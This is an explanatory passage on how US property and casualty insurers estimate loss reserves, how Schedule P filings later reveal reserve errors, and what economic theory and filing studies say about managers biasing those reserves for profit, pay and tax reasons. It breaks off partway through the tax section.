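# Insurers' manipulation of loss reserves and what it shows about self-assessed risk

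## How loss reserves are set and how their errors come to light

A loss reserve is the liability an insurer records for claims that have occurred but that it has not fully paid. The insurer estimates the amount itself. For property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, buildings, workplace injuries and legal liability, the reserve is usually the largest liability on the balance sheet, and any change in it alters reported profit. Since the 1980s, accounting and insurance researchers have used loss reserves to study how companies behave when they report a number that matters to them and that outsiders cannot easily check at the time. Outsiders can check it later because US insurers file ten years of revisions to their estimates. Most self-assessed risks leave no such record. For example, companies that build the most capable AI models estimate the chance that those models will cause a catastrophe,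 but there are no settled claims to check those estimates against.

### Why an insurer has to estimate

Unlike a manufacturer, which knows what a product cost to make before selling it, an insurer collects the premium before it knows the cost, sometimes long before. The open textbook chapter *Loss Reserving* splits the wait into a reporting delay, from the accident until the insurer hears of it, and a settlement delay, from then until the claim is closed.

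Friedland (2010) follows one car accident through both delays in *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for trainee actuaries. The accident happened on 15 November 2008. The insurer heard about it on 20 February 2009, and a claims adjuster estimated the cost at $15,000. By September the estimate, including what the insurer had already paid, was $32,000. The insurer closed the claim in March 2010 at a total of $26,000, reopened it ten months later, incurred legal costs, and closed it for the last time in March 2012 at $49,000. The final cost was more than three times the adjuster's first estimate, even though that estimate was reasonable given what the adjuster knew.

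A case reserve is the adjuster's estimate of what the insurer still has to pay on a known claim. Even at this level, insurers can choose their method. Suppose a patient sues a doctor whose policy pays at most $1 million, and the insurer's lawyer sees an 80 percent chance of paying nothing and a 20 percent chance of paying the full million. According to Friedland, some insurers would record $0 (the most likely outcome), some $200,000 (the expected value) and some $1 million (the maximum).

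By 31 December 2008, the car accident had happened and the insurer was liable for it, but nobody at the company knew. The insurer's accounts for that date had to allow for it anyway. Insurers call the reserve for such claims "incurred but not reported", or IBNR. Actuaries often use the term more broadly, to include reopened claims and the further growth they expect in known claims, such as the climb from $15,000 to $49,000. In the US industry data that Friedland cites, case reserves made up less than half of all unpaid claims, and no adjuster had assigned the rest to any particular claim.

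How long insurers take to learn the full cost of claims depends on the type of insurance. For damage to cars, they generally know within a year or two. In medical malpractice and workers' compensation, some claims take more than fifteen years to settle because injuries can emerge slowly, treatment can last decades, and lawsuits can take years. With asbestos, a notorious example, people fell ill many years after exposure, and changes in the law produced large losses long after the policies had expired. Actuaries call such business "long-tail", and errors in its reserve estimates can take the longest to demonstrate.

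### From claims data to the recorded figure

To set loss reserves, actuaries start with a table that groups claims by accident year, the year in which the insured event happened, and shows how the total paid on each year's claims grows as the claims age. Recent years have fewer figures, so the known figures form a triangle, and the actuary has to estimate the rest of the table.

The most common way to estimate future claim payments is the chain-ladder method, which assumes that recent claims will grow in the same proportions as older ones did. *Loss Reserving* works through an example with ten accident years, 2004 to 2013. For the nine years with second-year data, total payments by the end of the second year were 1.4925 times total payments by the end of the first. The insurer had paid 5,676 (in thousands) for 2013 accidents by the end of that year, so the method predicts a total of 5,676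 × 1.4925 = 8,471 by the end of 2014. The next year's growth factor is 1.0778, which brings the predicted total to 9,130 by the end of 2015.

| Accident year | Paid by end of first year | By end of second year | By end of third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,291 | 7,649 | *8,244* |
| 2013 | 5,676 | *8,471* | *9,130* |

*Italic figures are predictions; amounts in thousands.*

The actuary continues this way through the last factor, which is only 1.001 in this example. The reserve for an accident year is the predicted final total minus what the insurer has already paid. The first two steps alone account for 9,130 − 5,676 = 3,454 of the 2013 reserve.

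The actuary has to use judgment to choose the factors. In Friedland's data on US private car insurance, reported claims grew by a factor of between 1.159 and 1.184 from the first year to the second, across five accident years. The five factors average 1.168, and the latest three average 1.164. Friedland picks 1.164 but acknowledges that other actuaries would choose different factors from the same data, sometimes very different ones.

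The choice matters most for the "tail factor", the allowance for growth beyond the oldest data in the triangle, because it affects every accident year at once and is based on the least data. Suppose an insurer expects its open accident years to cost $1,000 million in total and has already paid $800 million. Raising the tail factor by 1 percent adds $10 million to the expected cost, which increases the $200 million reserve by 5 percent.

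Chain-ladder also fails when past claims are no longer a guide to future ones, for instance because the insurer has changed how it handles claims or entered a new line of business. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007), US actuaries should therefore consider using more than one method, and should choose assumptions with no known significant bias in either direction. A common target is the actuarial central estimate, which the standard defines as "an expected value over the range of reasonably possible outcomes". Because the range covers only "reasonably possible" outcomes, the actuary may leave out extreme events if nobody can reliably estimate what they would add to the average.

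The actuary may draw a range of reasonable estimates around the central estimate. This range covers the figures an actuary would accept as a reserve, and it is much narrower than the range of possible claim outcomes, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *An Overview for P/C Insurers’ Audit Committees* (2020), a guide for company directors. It typically doesn't account for sudden changes in the law, the courts or the economy.

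Management then decides what reserve to record. This figure, called management's best estimate, may differ from the actuary's. The Academy advises directors to ask why the two differ and whether management's position within the actuary's range has shifted over the years.

The board of every US insurer, apart from some exempt companies, must appoint a qualified actuary to give regulators a separate opinion on the recorded reserves each year. The actuary can be a consultant or an employee of the insurer. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024), reserves are reasonable if they fall within a range of estimates that the actuary considers reasonable. If they fall below that range, the actuary must call them deficient and state the minimum acceptable amount. Reserves above the range are redundant. An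 actuary can also qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

Nearly all actuarial opinions describe the company's reserves as "reasonable", but that word allows a wide range. In an example from the *Financial Analysis Handbook* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, an actuary arrives at a point estimate of 20,000 and a range from 17,000 to 23,000. The company records 17,100, which is 2,900 below the point estimate, and the opinion can still be "reasonable". The public sees the opinion, while regulators also receive a confidential summary comparing the actuary's numbers with the company's. As a rule of thumb, the handbook treats a shortfall as worrying once it exceeds 5 percent of the insurer's surplus, which is its assets minus its liabilities.

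### What a smaller reserve does to profit

An insurer counts a claim as a cost when the accident happens, whether or not it has paid anyone yet. Incurred losses are therefore the claims it has paid plus the reserve for those it has not. Take a new insurer in its first year, with $100 million of premiums and $30 million of claims already paid, and leave out its running expenses:

| $ million | Reserve of 40 | Reserve of 39 |
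|---|---|---|
| Premiums earned | 100 | 100 |
| Incurred losses (30 paid + reserve) | 70 | 69 |
| **Pre-tax profit** | **30** | **31** |

Lowering a loss reserve by a dollar raises pre-tax profit by a dollar, even though no cash has moved and no claim has changed. For the US industry, the NAIC's *2025 annual property and casualty and title insurance industries analysis report* puts premiums earned in 2025 at $958.7 billion and incurred losses at $551.8 billion, both after reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). Lowering the estimate of those losses by 1 percent would have added about $5.5 billion to pre-tax profit.

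If the claims in the example do cost another $40 million, the insurer will have to charge the missing $1 million against a later year's profit, which cancels the extra profit it reported earlier. Over-reserving has the opposite effect, delaying profit until the insurer lowers its estimate.

Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, reports that reserves tend to make up between 40 and 50 percent of a US property and casualty insurer's liabilities, with an average of 42.2 percent in his sample for 1992 to 2008. Whether an error is dangerous depends on the size of the reserves relative to the surplus. According to the NAIC handbook, an insurer whose reserves are three times its surplus would lose the whole surplus if the reserves proved a third too low. If the insurer in the handbook's earlier example had that ratio, it would have reserves of 20,000 and a surplus of about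 6,670. Moving from the actuary's point estimate to the bottom of the reasonable range would then raise the surplus by 3,000 before tax, or 45 percent.

### How the error comes to light

Each year the insurer revises its estimate of what its old claims will cost. This revision is called reserve development, and it is adverse if the estimate rises and favourable if it falls. US insurers report these revisions in Schedule P, a part of the annual filing to regulators that has a row for each accident year and a column for each year-end over the past decade. Each row shows how the company's estimate for a single year's accidents changed over time.

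Risk & Insurance's *Workers’ Comp Reserve Releases Top $5 Billion Again but Carry Less Weight* (2026) reports on an analysis by S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data firm, of insurers' Schedule P filings. US insurers recorded $18.79 billion of favourable development on earlier years in 2025, more than three times the 2024 figure. All of it counted towards 2025 profit, though the accidents had happened earlier.

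Researchers turn the same table into a single number, the reserve error:

> Reserve error = incurred losses as estimated at the end of year *t* − incurred losses for the same accidents as estimated at the end of year *t + n*

Eastman sets *n* at five years. The error is positive if the insurer over-reserved and negative if it under-reserved. Payments made before the end of year *t* appear in both totals and cancel out, so only the error in the reserve remains. To compare large insurers with small ones, researchers usually divide the error by the company's total assets.

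Eastman works the calculation through for ACE American Insurance Company, using its filing for 2011:

| Accident year | Estimate at end of 2006 ($m) | Estimate at end of 2011 ($m) | Difference ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | 6,226.1 | 6,556.0 | −329.9 |
| 2002 | 1,764.7 | 1,698.7 | 66.0 |
| 2003 | 2,129.0 | 1,922.9 | 206.1 |
| 2004 | 2,603.7 | 2,172.9 | 430.8 |
| 2005 | 3,284.3 | 2,774.7 | 509.6 |
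| 2006 | 3,062.7 | 2,601.2 | 461.5 |
| **Total** | **19,070.5** | **17,726.4** | **1,344.1** |

At the end of 2006 ACE American estimated its incurred losses at $19,070.5 million. Five years later it put the cost of the same accidents at $17,726.4 million, so it had over-reserved by $1,344.1 million, or about 7 percent of the original estimate. This is a net figure, because the company had set aside some $330 million too little for accidents before 2002.

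Reserve errors are unusually good data for researchers who study how managers manipulate accounts. Most companies' accounts are full of accruals, entries for income or costs on which no cash has yet changed hands, and outsiders rarely learn what the right figure would have been. Researchers usually predict a company's "normal" accruals with a regression and treat whatever it fails to explain as a sign of manipulation, but an unexplained accrual may only mean that the regression was poor. Eastman, drawing on a 2000 paper by McNichols, lists the advantages of the reserve error: it concerns one specific entry, that entry is large enough to matter, and the company itself later files the correction. Private companies and mutuals (insurers owned by their policyholders) also have to file, so the evidence extends beyond firms listed on a stock exchange.

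The comparison directly measures error, so Eastman's description of it as "a direct measure of managerial bias" is too strong. ACE American's $1.3 billion could reflect deliberate padding, ordinary caution, or claims that turned out cheaper than anyone expected. The later figure is also an estimate by the same company, and five years may be too soon to know what long-tail claims will cost. To find bias, researchers have to compare many insurers and check whether the errors tend to go in one direction when the company stands to gain from it.

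### Who reads the number

What an insurer stands to gain depends on who is reading. The literature that Eastman reviews, together with the Academy's account of how the tax authorities use Schedule P, gives roughly this picture:

| Reader | What depends on the reserve | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency regulators | Whether the insurer looks weak enough to need closer scrutiny | Down |
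| Price regulators | What premiums the insurer may charge | Disputed: a low reserve supports a low price, a high one supports a request for more |
| Tax authorities | The size of the insurer's deduction for unpaid claims | Up |
| Investors | Whether profits look high and steady | Down in bad years, up in good ones |
| Rating agencies | The financial strength rating, without which many corporate customers will not buy | Down |
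| Executives' pay committees | Whether managers earn their bonuses | Down if a bonus is within reach; up if profit is already past the maximum or hopelessly short |

The insurer is one reader that wants the figure to be right. Friedland describes how a company that believes too low a reserve can overestimate the profitability of its policies, cut its prices and attract more business that loses money. An inflated reserve can also do damage by driving prices up and customers away. These risks give insurers a stronger reason to estimate carefully than to report carefully, because management can set prices from its actuary's estimate and still record a different number in the accounts.

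## What theory predicts when a firm reports its own liability

An insurer that records less than it expects to pay gains something today but takes a risk. The algebraic model below illustrates which insurers have the most reason to do this. Its numbers are invented, and it is simpler than the published theories discussed after it.

### A model of shading

Suppose management believes claims will cost a certain amount and records *u* less than that, a practice known as shading. Each dollar of understatement is worth *B* to management, perhaps through a bonus or a better rating. The cost of shading is c·u²/(2σ), where σ is the width of the range of reserves the insurer could defend to an auditor, and *c* measures how heavily auditors, regulators and courts penalise understatement. Because *u* is squared, the first dollar is nearly free and each further dollar costs more. A wider range makes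 the same understatement cheaper. Management chooses the *u* that maximises

> B·u − c·u²/(2σ)

One more dollar of understatement brings in B and costs c·u/σ. Management stops where the two are equal:

> u = Bσ/c

With B = 0.5 and c = 1, an insurer understates its liability by $10 million if its defensible range is $20 million, and by $40 million if the range is $80 million. The bias grows with both the reward and the uncertainty. Management can reach these understatements without inventing a number, by choosing the lower growth factor or the more optimistic method whenever the data allow either.

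B can also be negative, for example when the tax deduction matters most to the insurer. In that case *u* is negative too, and the insurer over-reserves.

The lines of business with the widest ranges also tend to be those where reserves matter most to profit. Balcarek (1966), in *Effect of Loss Reserve Margins in Calendar Year Results*, observed that reserve inaccuracies particularly affect yearly results in injury liability and workers' compensation, where reserves are very large relative to premiums. If reserves are three times yearly premiums, a 5 percent error in reserves changes profit by 15 percent of premiums.

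The model's weakest assumption is that management knows the true cost. Management has only a belief about it, so the later reserve error will contain honest mistakes as well as deliberate misstatement.

### Why reports bunch at a limit

Some rewards are all-or-nothing, such as staying above the level of capital at which a regulator steps in. Suppose that clearing such a limit is worth *T* and that management has no other reason to shade. An insurer that is short of the limit by *d* has to understate its reserve by *d*, at a cost of c·d²/(2σ). It gains from doing so if that cost is no more than T, which means

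> d² ≤ 2σT/c

With c = 1, T = 10 and σ = 20, the right-hand side is 400, so every insurer within $20 million of the limit shades its reported reserves enough to cross it. Raising σ to 80 increases the right-hand side to 1,600 and the distance to $40 million.

These insurers stop at the limit because understating further would cost them more and gain them nothing. The table starts with ten insurers in each $10 million band and shows where their reports fall.

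| Position relative to the limit ($m) | True number | Reported, σ = 20 | Reported, σ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 below | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 to 30 below | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 to 20 below | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 below | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 above | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 to 20 above | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Real reports would be less tidy because insurers differ in what they gain and risk, and some would aim a little above the limit for safety. A researcher should therefore expect unusually many reports just above the limit and unusually few just below it. In this model, the insurers furthest below the limit report honestly because they cannot profitably reach it, so the weakest companies need not be the ones that understate their liabilities most.

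The same logic applies to a profit target or the minimum profit needed for a bonus. *Can Earnings Manipulation Create Value* describes Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser's 1999 model of a bonus threshold. It also cites Burgstahler and Dichev's estimate that 30 to 44 percent of firms with small losses turn them into reported profits.

### How understatement unwinds

Deliberately misstating a loss reserve moves profit from one year to another without creating any. Suppose an insurer earns 100 a year but wants to report 110, and must correct each year's reserve shortfall in the next.

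| Year | True profit | New shortfall | Correction of last year's shortfall | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | −10 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | −20 | 110 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | −30 | 70 |

In the second year the insurer has to understate by 20, because the first 10 only cancels the correction. Profit is still raised by 10 each year, but with c = 1 and σ = 20 the cost of understating rises from 2.5 in the first year to 10 in the second and 22.5 in the third. When the insurer stops in year 4, it takes the whole correction at once. With long-tail claims the corrections come later, but the total shortfall still has to grow by 10 every year to keep profit 10 higher.

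Growth makes under-reserving easier to sustain. An insurer that always keeps its reserves 5 percent too low raises its profit each year by 5 percent of that year's increase in reserves. To gain 10 a year, it has to add 200 a year to its reserves. Once the reserves stop growing, the gain disappears, and if they shrink, the old shortfall reduces profit.

Fast growth followed by adverse development is weak evidence of shading, because honest underestimates also lead to low prices and new customers. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* tries to separate the two explanations in US general liability insurance before its mid-1980s crisis by comparing insurers' premium growth with later revisions to their loss forecasts. The pattern fits moral hazard, in which an insurer underprices because others would bear part of the loss, better than it fits honest differences in information.

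### Why managers smooth profits

An insurer can also over-reserve in a good year and release the excess in a bad one, which steadies its reported profits. Economists have offered several reasons why a manager would want this.

One motive for smoothing income is cheaper credit, the subject of *An Explanation for Accounting Income Smoothing* (Trueman and Titman, 1988). *Earnings Management and the Revelation Principle* (Arya, Glover and Sunder, 1998) illustrates the idea with two equally common types of firm. A safe firm earns 150 every period. A risky one earns 300 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. After two periods, the firm borrows 100 from a lender that needs an expected return of 10 percent and sees only reported profit. If the lender knew the firm was risky, it would charge 22.2 percent, because it would expect to be repaid only nine times in ten.

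The risky firm always reports 150 in the first period and whatever is left in the second. If it had one good period and one bad, which happens 18 percent of the time, it reports 150 twice, so the lender can't tell it from a safe firm and charges both about 11.7 percent. The risky firm then saves more than ten percentage points, while safe firms pay an extra 1.7 points.

This theory fits insurers imperfectly. It assumes that the firm knows its profit exactly and that any misstatement reverses within one period, but a long-tail reserve can stay wrong for a decade. An insurer's main creditors are its policyholders, so the closest equivalent to a lower interest rate is a good financial strength rating. A careful reader of Schedule P can also eventually see when profits were smooth because the insurer revised its reserves.

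*A Theory of Income and Dividend Smoothing Based on Incumbency Rents* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1995) explains smoothing by managers' concern for job security. It assumes that managers want to keep their positions and avoid interference, and that the people judging them give recent results more weight than old ones. After an excellent year, a manager's job is safe, so the manager does better to save some profit for a year when it may be needed. After a terrible year, the manager may lose the job before next year, so it is worth reporting some of next year's profit early, even though this lowers next year's results.

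For insurers, the doubtful assumption is that old results matter less over time. Schedule P continues to show old shortfalls, and a regulator can hold them against current management. Mutual insurers also have no shareholders to remove managers, although a regulator can still intervene. Acharya and Lambrecht (2015), in *A Theory of Income Smoothing When Insiders Know More Than Outsiders*, model managers who avoid intervention by reporting what outsiders already expect, so reported income moves only partway towards the true figure each year. Applied to reserves, this would mean that insurers recognise bad news gradually, through several upward revisions in a row. In the model, good independent auditing reduces the problem.

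Owners may even prefer manipulated reports. Arya and colleagues give an example in which an owner who sees profits directly fires managers too readily, and so must pay more to hire them. The owner's expected payoff is 7 with direct observation and 11 when managers can hide a bad first year. But the example leaves out policyholders, who would bear much of the cost of late news about an insurer's reserves and have no part in the bargain between owner and manager.

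### Why readers' suspicion does not stop it

Insurers may understate their reserves even if everyone knows they do it and readers can add something back to the reported figure. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, calls it a fallacy to think that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying".

Suppose readers expect every insurer to understate its reserve by $10 million. An insurer that honestly reports $100 million will look as if it owes $110 million, so it has to report $90 million for readers to reach the right figure. Readers end up with accurate information, but every insurer still bears the cost of understating. Jiang (2025) solves the simplest version in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes. With a reward of one per unit of bias b and a cost of ½cb², the manager chooses a bias of 1/c, investors subtract exactly 1/c, and the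 manager bears a cost of 1/(2c) with no gain.

In Stein's own model managers raise this year's earnings by secretly borrowing from next year's at a bad rate, for example by cutting a worthwhile investment. They plan to sell a fraction *s* of their shares at the current price. If *r* is the discount rate and *a* is the weight investors give to current earnings when forecasting future ones, managers keep borrowing until the last dollar costs next year's earnings

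> (1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + s·a/r)

With r = 0.1, s = 0.2 and a = 0.1, this comes to $1.65. A manager who did not care about the current share price would stop at $1.10.

Several of these assumptions fail for insurers. Understating a reserve sacrifices no investment, so it may cost the insurer much less than the borrowing in Stein's model. Outsiders eventually see the shortfall in Schedule P, whereas investors in Stein's model never see the borrowing directly. Private and mutual insurers have no share price to support. A capital rule with a fixed threshold uses the reported reserve without adjusting for expected understatement, so an insurer that understates its reserve enough to meet the threshold does gain.

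Readers can undo the bias only if they know how large it is. Jiang sets out a model by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) in which investors do not know how much a manager gains from a high price, or whether the manager wants one at all. They then raise their valuation by only β for each extra dollar the manager reports:

> β = V / (V + (β/c)²·X)

V is the variance of the firm's true value and X is the variance of the manager's incentive. If investors know the incentive exactly (X = 0), β is 1 and they can recover the firm's true value. If V = 1, c = 1 and X = 4, β falls to one half. Some managers then get away with overstatement, while investors discount honest good news. This is probably the closest match to insurance, where tax, ratings and bonuses push the reserve in different directions and outsiders rarely know which matters most to a given company.

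### Whether a contract can secure an honest report

The owner could also try to change the reward. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study two parties who share a risk when one of them can falsify the outcome at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that prevents all falsification pays a fixed amount for lower outcomes and, for higher ones, an amount that rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar reported. Tying the payment less closely to the report reduces the gain from lying, but it also leaves more of the risk with the party who already bore it.

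Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, conclude more pessimistically that even the best available contract allows some manipulation, unless the manager can afford to buy the whole firm. The owner in their model observes neither the manager's effort nor true profit, so the bonus must depend on reported profit. They assume that the first dollar of falsification costs nothing at the margin, so any bonus that rises with reported profit produces some falsification. Removing the bonus would also remove the incentive to work.

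Crocker and Slemrod's assumption about the first dollar fits loss reserves, because a small move within the actuary's reasonable range is almost impossible to punish. Their assumption that the owner can never base pay on true profit fits less well, since an insurer could hold back bonuses until the claims have settled. Recovering a bonus that has already been paid is harder. They describe how Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company, paid more than $50 million in bonuses after reporting a profit for the first half of 2003, then restated its earnings downwards. A dozen executives volunteered to return $8.6 million, and the company sued three others for $10.4 million.

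### What to look for in the filings

These theories make predictions that researchers can check against reserve errors. For each one, the useful comparison is with what honest mistakes would produce.

| If insurers shade | If the errors are honest |
|---|---|
| Reserves err on the low side where a low figure pays, and on the high side where tax rewards a high one | The direction has nothing to do with the reward |
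| The average bias is larger in long-tail lines | Errors are larger in long-tail lines, but in both directions |
| Reports bunch just above a limit, with a gap below that widens in long-tail lines | Reports spread smoothly across the limit |
| Insurers over-reserve in years that are otherwise good and under-reserve in bad ones | Errors are unrelated to the rest of the year's profit |
| Under-reserving goes with growth, and large corrections follow when growth stops | Growth can still go with under-reserving, because honest underpricing attracts customers |
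| Tougher audits or penalties shift the average error towards zero | Better checking may narrow the spread, with no average bias to remove |

Even when reserves are clearly biased, the motive may be unclear. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* (2012) reports that financially weak insurers under-reserve more than others but doubts that they do it to avoid solvency monitoring. A change in the courts or in medical costs can also push the whole industry's reserves off in the same direction. *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* concludes that this happened in general liability. The more informative tests therefore compare insurers that faced the same surprises in the same year but had different amounts to gain from misreporting.

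## Filing studies: profit, pay, tax and price regulation

US insurers often over-reserve as well as under-reserve. *The Influence of Income Tax Rules on Insurance Reserves* (Bradford and Logue, 1999) compares the industry's first estimate of each accident year's losses with its estimate five years later, for five lines of business and accident years 1980 to 1990. Of the 55 comparisons, 30 show under-reserving, 23 show over-reserving and two show no change. The largest errors were in medical malpractice, where the estimate for 1983 accidents rose by 41 percent and the estimate for 1989 accidents fell by 21 percent. Five years is early for this line because the US Treasury's standard payment pattern assumes that insurers have paid only 54 percent of malpractice losses by then.

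Other samples show more over-reserving. Zhang's *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* reviews the older results. Anderson followed 36 insurers from 1955 to 1964 and found that they moved from heavy over-reserving towards accuracy or even under-reserving. Bierens and Bradford concluded that US insurers systematically over-reserved between 1983 and 1993. This seems to conflict with the large industry-wide shortfalls on accidents from 1983 to 1985, perhaps because industry totals give most weight to the biggest companies.

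General optimism can't explain errors that so often run towards over-reserving, though industry-wide surprises might.

### Profit

The early studies of smoothing looked at car liability insurance. Weiss (1985) studied 16 large insurers from 1955 to 1975. According to Eastman, she found that they under-reserved more when claims and expenses took up a large share of premiums (a high combined ratio). Grace (1990) studied 61 insurers from 1966 to 1979 and found more under-reserving at those with higher average income over the previous three years. This fits smoothing if managers treat past profit as a level they have to maintain.

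Inflation is a rival explanation for both results. If claims costs rise unexpectedly, an insurer has a bad year and later finds that its reserves were too low, even if it made no attempt to smooth its profits. Weiss also found that outside economic changes affected reserve errors.

Beaver, McNichols and Nelson (2003), in *Management of the loss reserve accrual and the distribution of earnings*, used a far larger sample of 11,460 firm-years (one insurer in one year) from 1988 to 1997 and compared reserves across the whole range of reported profit. Insurers with small profits under-reserved the most, including relative to those with small losses, and the most profitable insurers over-reserved the most.

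The lower half of this pattern fits a threshold at zero better than it fits smoothing. Zhang points out that if insurers only wanted steadier profits, those with the largest losses should under-reserve most. A threshold at zero gives them no reason to do so. Smoothing does predict the over-reserving that Beaver and colleagues found among the most profitable insurers.

Public companies and mutuals managed their reserves to avoid reporting losses, but private companies did not. One possible reason is that the owners of a private company can ask its managers directly about the year's results. Managers of mutuals may worry more about regulators, ratings or their own jobs. Financially healthy insurers also used reserves to avoid reporting losses. However, *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, which tests many motives together, finds no sign of loss avoidance.

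An insurer that belongs to a group can also move profit to a sister company through reinsurance, which a stand-alone insurer cannot do. Eastman describes a 2016 study in which Berry-Stölzle, Carson and Song found that stand-alone insurers used their reserves to smooth profits more than insurers in groups did. Honest error alone gives no obvious reason for this difference, although the two kinds of insurer may also differ in size and business.

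### When the error is part of the profit

The profit studies have a circularity problem, which Weiss had already recognised, because the reserve error is part of the profit that researchers use to explain it. Suppose twenty insurers each honestly report a profit of $10 million. Claims later cost ten of them $5 million more than anyone expected and the other ten $5 million less.

| $ million | Reported profit | Reserve error | Profit with hindsight |
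|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unlucky insurers | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Ten lucky insurers | 10 | +5 | 15 |

The insurers only made honest forecasts, but a researcher who measures profit with hindsight will find that they under-reserved in bad years, over-reserved in good ones and reported exactly the same profit throughout, which looks like perfect smoothing.

Using reported profit creates a different problem. Honest under-estimates of reserves raise it, so under-reserving will tend to go with high profits. This would hide smoothing. It also makes one result from Beaver and colleagues more convincing, because the most profitable insurers were the most over-reserved, while honest errors should make them look under-reserved. The result around zero is less secure, because honest errors would also make insurers with small profits look more under-reserved than those with small losses. But such errors should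 make under-reserving rise gradually with profit, with no special change at zero.

Zhang (2014), in *Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Investment Income of Property/Casualty Insurance Companies*, tried to avoid the problem by using investment income. Reserve estimates do not determine this income, but it affects the total profit that managers may want to smooth. An insurer that smooths its profit should therefore over-reserve when its investments do well. In 11,210 insurer-years from 1996 to 2007, Zhang found that higher investment income was associated with more over-reserving, or less under-reserving. The effect was greater at mutuals than at shareholder-owned insurers.

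Zhang considers other links between investment income and reserve errors. High investment returns could encourage an insurer to accept riskier customers, but that would probably lead to under-reserving, the opposite of what Zhang found. Inflation is harder to dismiss, because high interest rates often accompany high expected inflation. If inflation then falls, claims will cost less than insurers honestly allowed for.

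Managers also partly control investment income, since they can choose when to sell a bond that has gained value. *Portfolio Management and Earnings Management* reports that when insurers lose money on underwriting, their investment decisions and reserve management tend to move together. If managers sell investments at a gain and under-reserve in the same bad year, high investment income will go with under-reserving. This overlap would weaken Zhang's result, so it can't easily account for that result, but it means the test lacks a fully independent measure of profit.

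An earlier version of Zhang's work, covering 1991 to 2012, reports larger reserve errors at insurers with riskier investments. Zhang attributes this to smoothing, because volatile returns give managers more to smooth. Alternatively, managers who like risk might choose both volatile investments and aggressive reserves.

### A null result on share sales

*Do Firms Issuing Equity Manage their Earnings?* (Beaver, McNichols and Nelson, 2000) found no evidence that insurers' managers manipulated reserves before their companies sold shares, even though they had a reason to make profits look good. The study covered 80 initial public offerings and 116 later share offerings by insurers between 1985 and 1997.

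They doubt that the test lacked statistical power, because they detected manipulation in the same sample, particularly by financially weak insurers. That only partly supports their view, because a test can detect a large effect among these insurers and still miss a small one in 196 offerings.

The result also raises doubts about earlier studies of other industries, which reported that companies inflated their profits before selling shares. Those studies had to estimate normal accruals. Beaver and colleagues suggest that companies may sell shares when sales and profits are growing unusually fast, which makes even honest accruals look extreme.

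Insurers may still care about their share price despite the null result, because a share offering has two effects that may roughly cancel. It raises the reward for under-reserving, but it also attracts scrutiny from investors, auditors and lawyers, which makes misstatement riskier.

### Pay

Bonuses with a floor and a cap give the clearest predictions about how pay affects reserves. Suppose a manager's bonus begins when profit reaches $50 million and stops growing at $80 million. At a true profit of $60 million, the manager gains from under-reserving because each extra dollar of profit raises the bonus. At $95 million, the manager can over-reserve by $15 million without losing any bonus and use the excess to raise profit later. At $20 million, the bonus is out of reach, so the manager also has reason to over-reserve and save some profit for next year.

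*Insurer Reserve Error and Executive Compensation* (Eckles and Halek, 2010) tested these predictions on errors in the reserve for the current year's accidents, using 348 firm-years from 63 insurers between 1992 and 2000. Managers who received no bonus, or whose bonus had probably reached its cap, tended to over-reserve, while those whose bonus was probably below the cap tended to under-reserve.

The circularity problem applies here too. An honest over-estimate lowers profit and can lose the manager a bonus, so honest errors alone could explain why managers without bonuses tended to over-reserve. The finding about capped bonuses is stronger evidence of manipulation. Under-reserving raises profit, so honest errors would put insurers that had under-reserved into the capped group, but Eckles and Halek found over-reserving there.

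Share-based pay can encourage over-reserving or under-reserving, depending on whether a manager is receiving shares or preparing to sell them. A company usually sets the exercise price of new stock options at the current share price, so managers about to receive options benefit from a low price, while managers exercising options and selling the shares benefit from a high one. Eckles and Halek found that managers who exercised options tended to under-reserve. According to Eastman, Eckles and Halek also found under-reserving by managers who held more restricted stock, which holders cannot sell until certain conditions are met.

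In *Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance*, Eckles, Halek and colleagues (2011) studied share awards at 54 insurers, using 311 firm-years from 1992 to 2004. Managers who received more of their pay as new restricted stock tended to over-reserve. This fits the theory that they wanted a low share price at the time of the award, because the same amount of pay would then buy more shares. The study did not test whether the reserves moved the price.

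Larger bonuses were also associated with over-reserving in this sample. This is harder to interpret because Eckles and colleagues did not have the terms of the bonus plans, so they could not tell whether a large bonus was at its cap. A large bonus could also reflect a good year, when tax and smoothing give the insurer other reasons to over-reserve. In a separate study that Eastman reviews, Browne, Ma and Wang (2009) found no link between reserves and the share of pay that came from bonuses, but they did find more under-reserving where executives' wealth depended more on the share price.

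Eckles and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between companies, so an insurer's constant caution alone cannot explain their result. They also repeated the analysis with the standard regression-based measures of profit manipulation and did not find similar results. Researchers who study pay without a later record of the error may therefore miss a pattern that reserve data can reveal.

Eastman's study found pay-related reserve management in shareholder-owned insurers but no sign of it in mutuals, although Beaver and colleagues found that mutuals under-reserve to avoid reporting losses. Eastman also found that the size and accuracy of reserve errors depend partly on the individual manager's style. This complicates the pay studies, because a cautious executive may both prefer a certain kind of pay package and over-reserve out of habit.

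### Tax

An insurer that over-reserves by a dollar deducts an extra dollar from this year's taxable income and adds it back later. If it adds the dollar back next year, its gain is

> t₁ − t₂/(1 + r)

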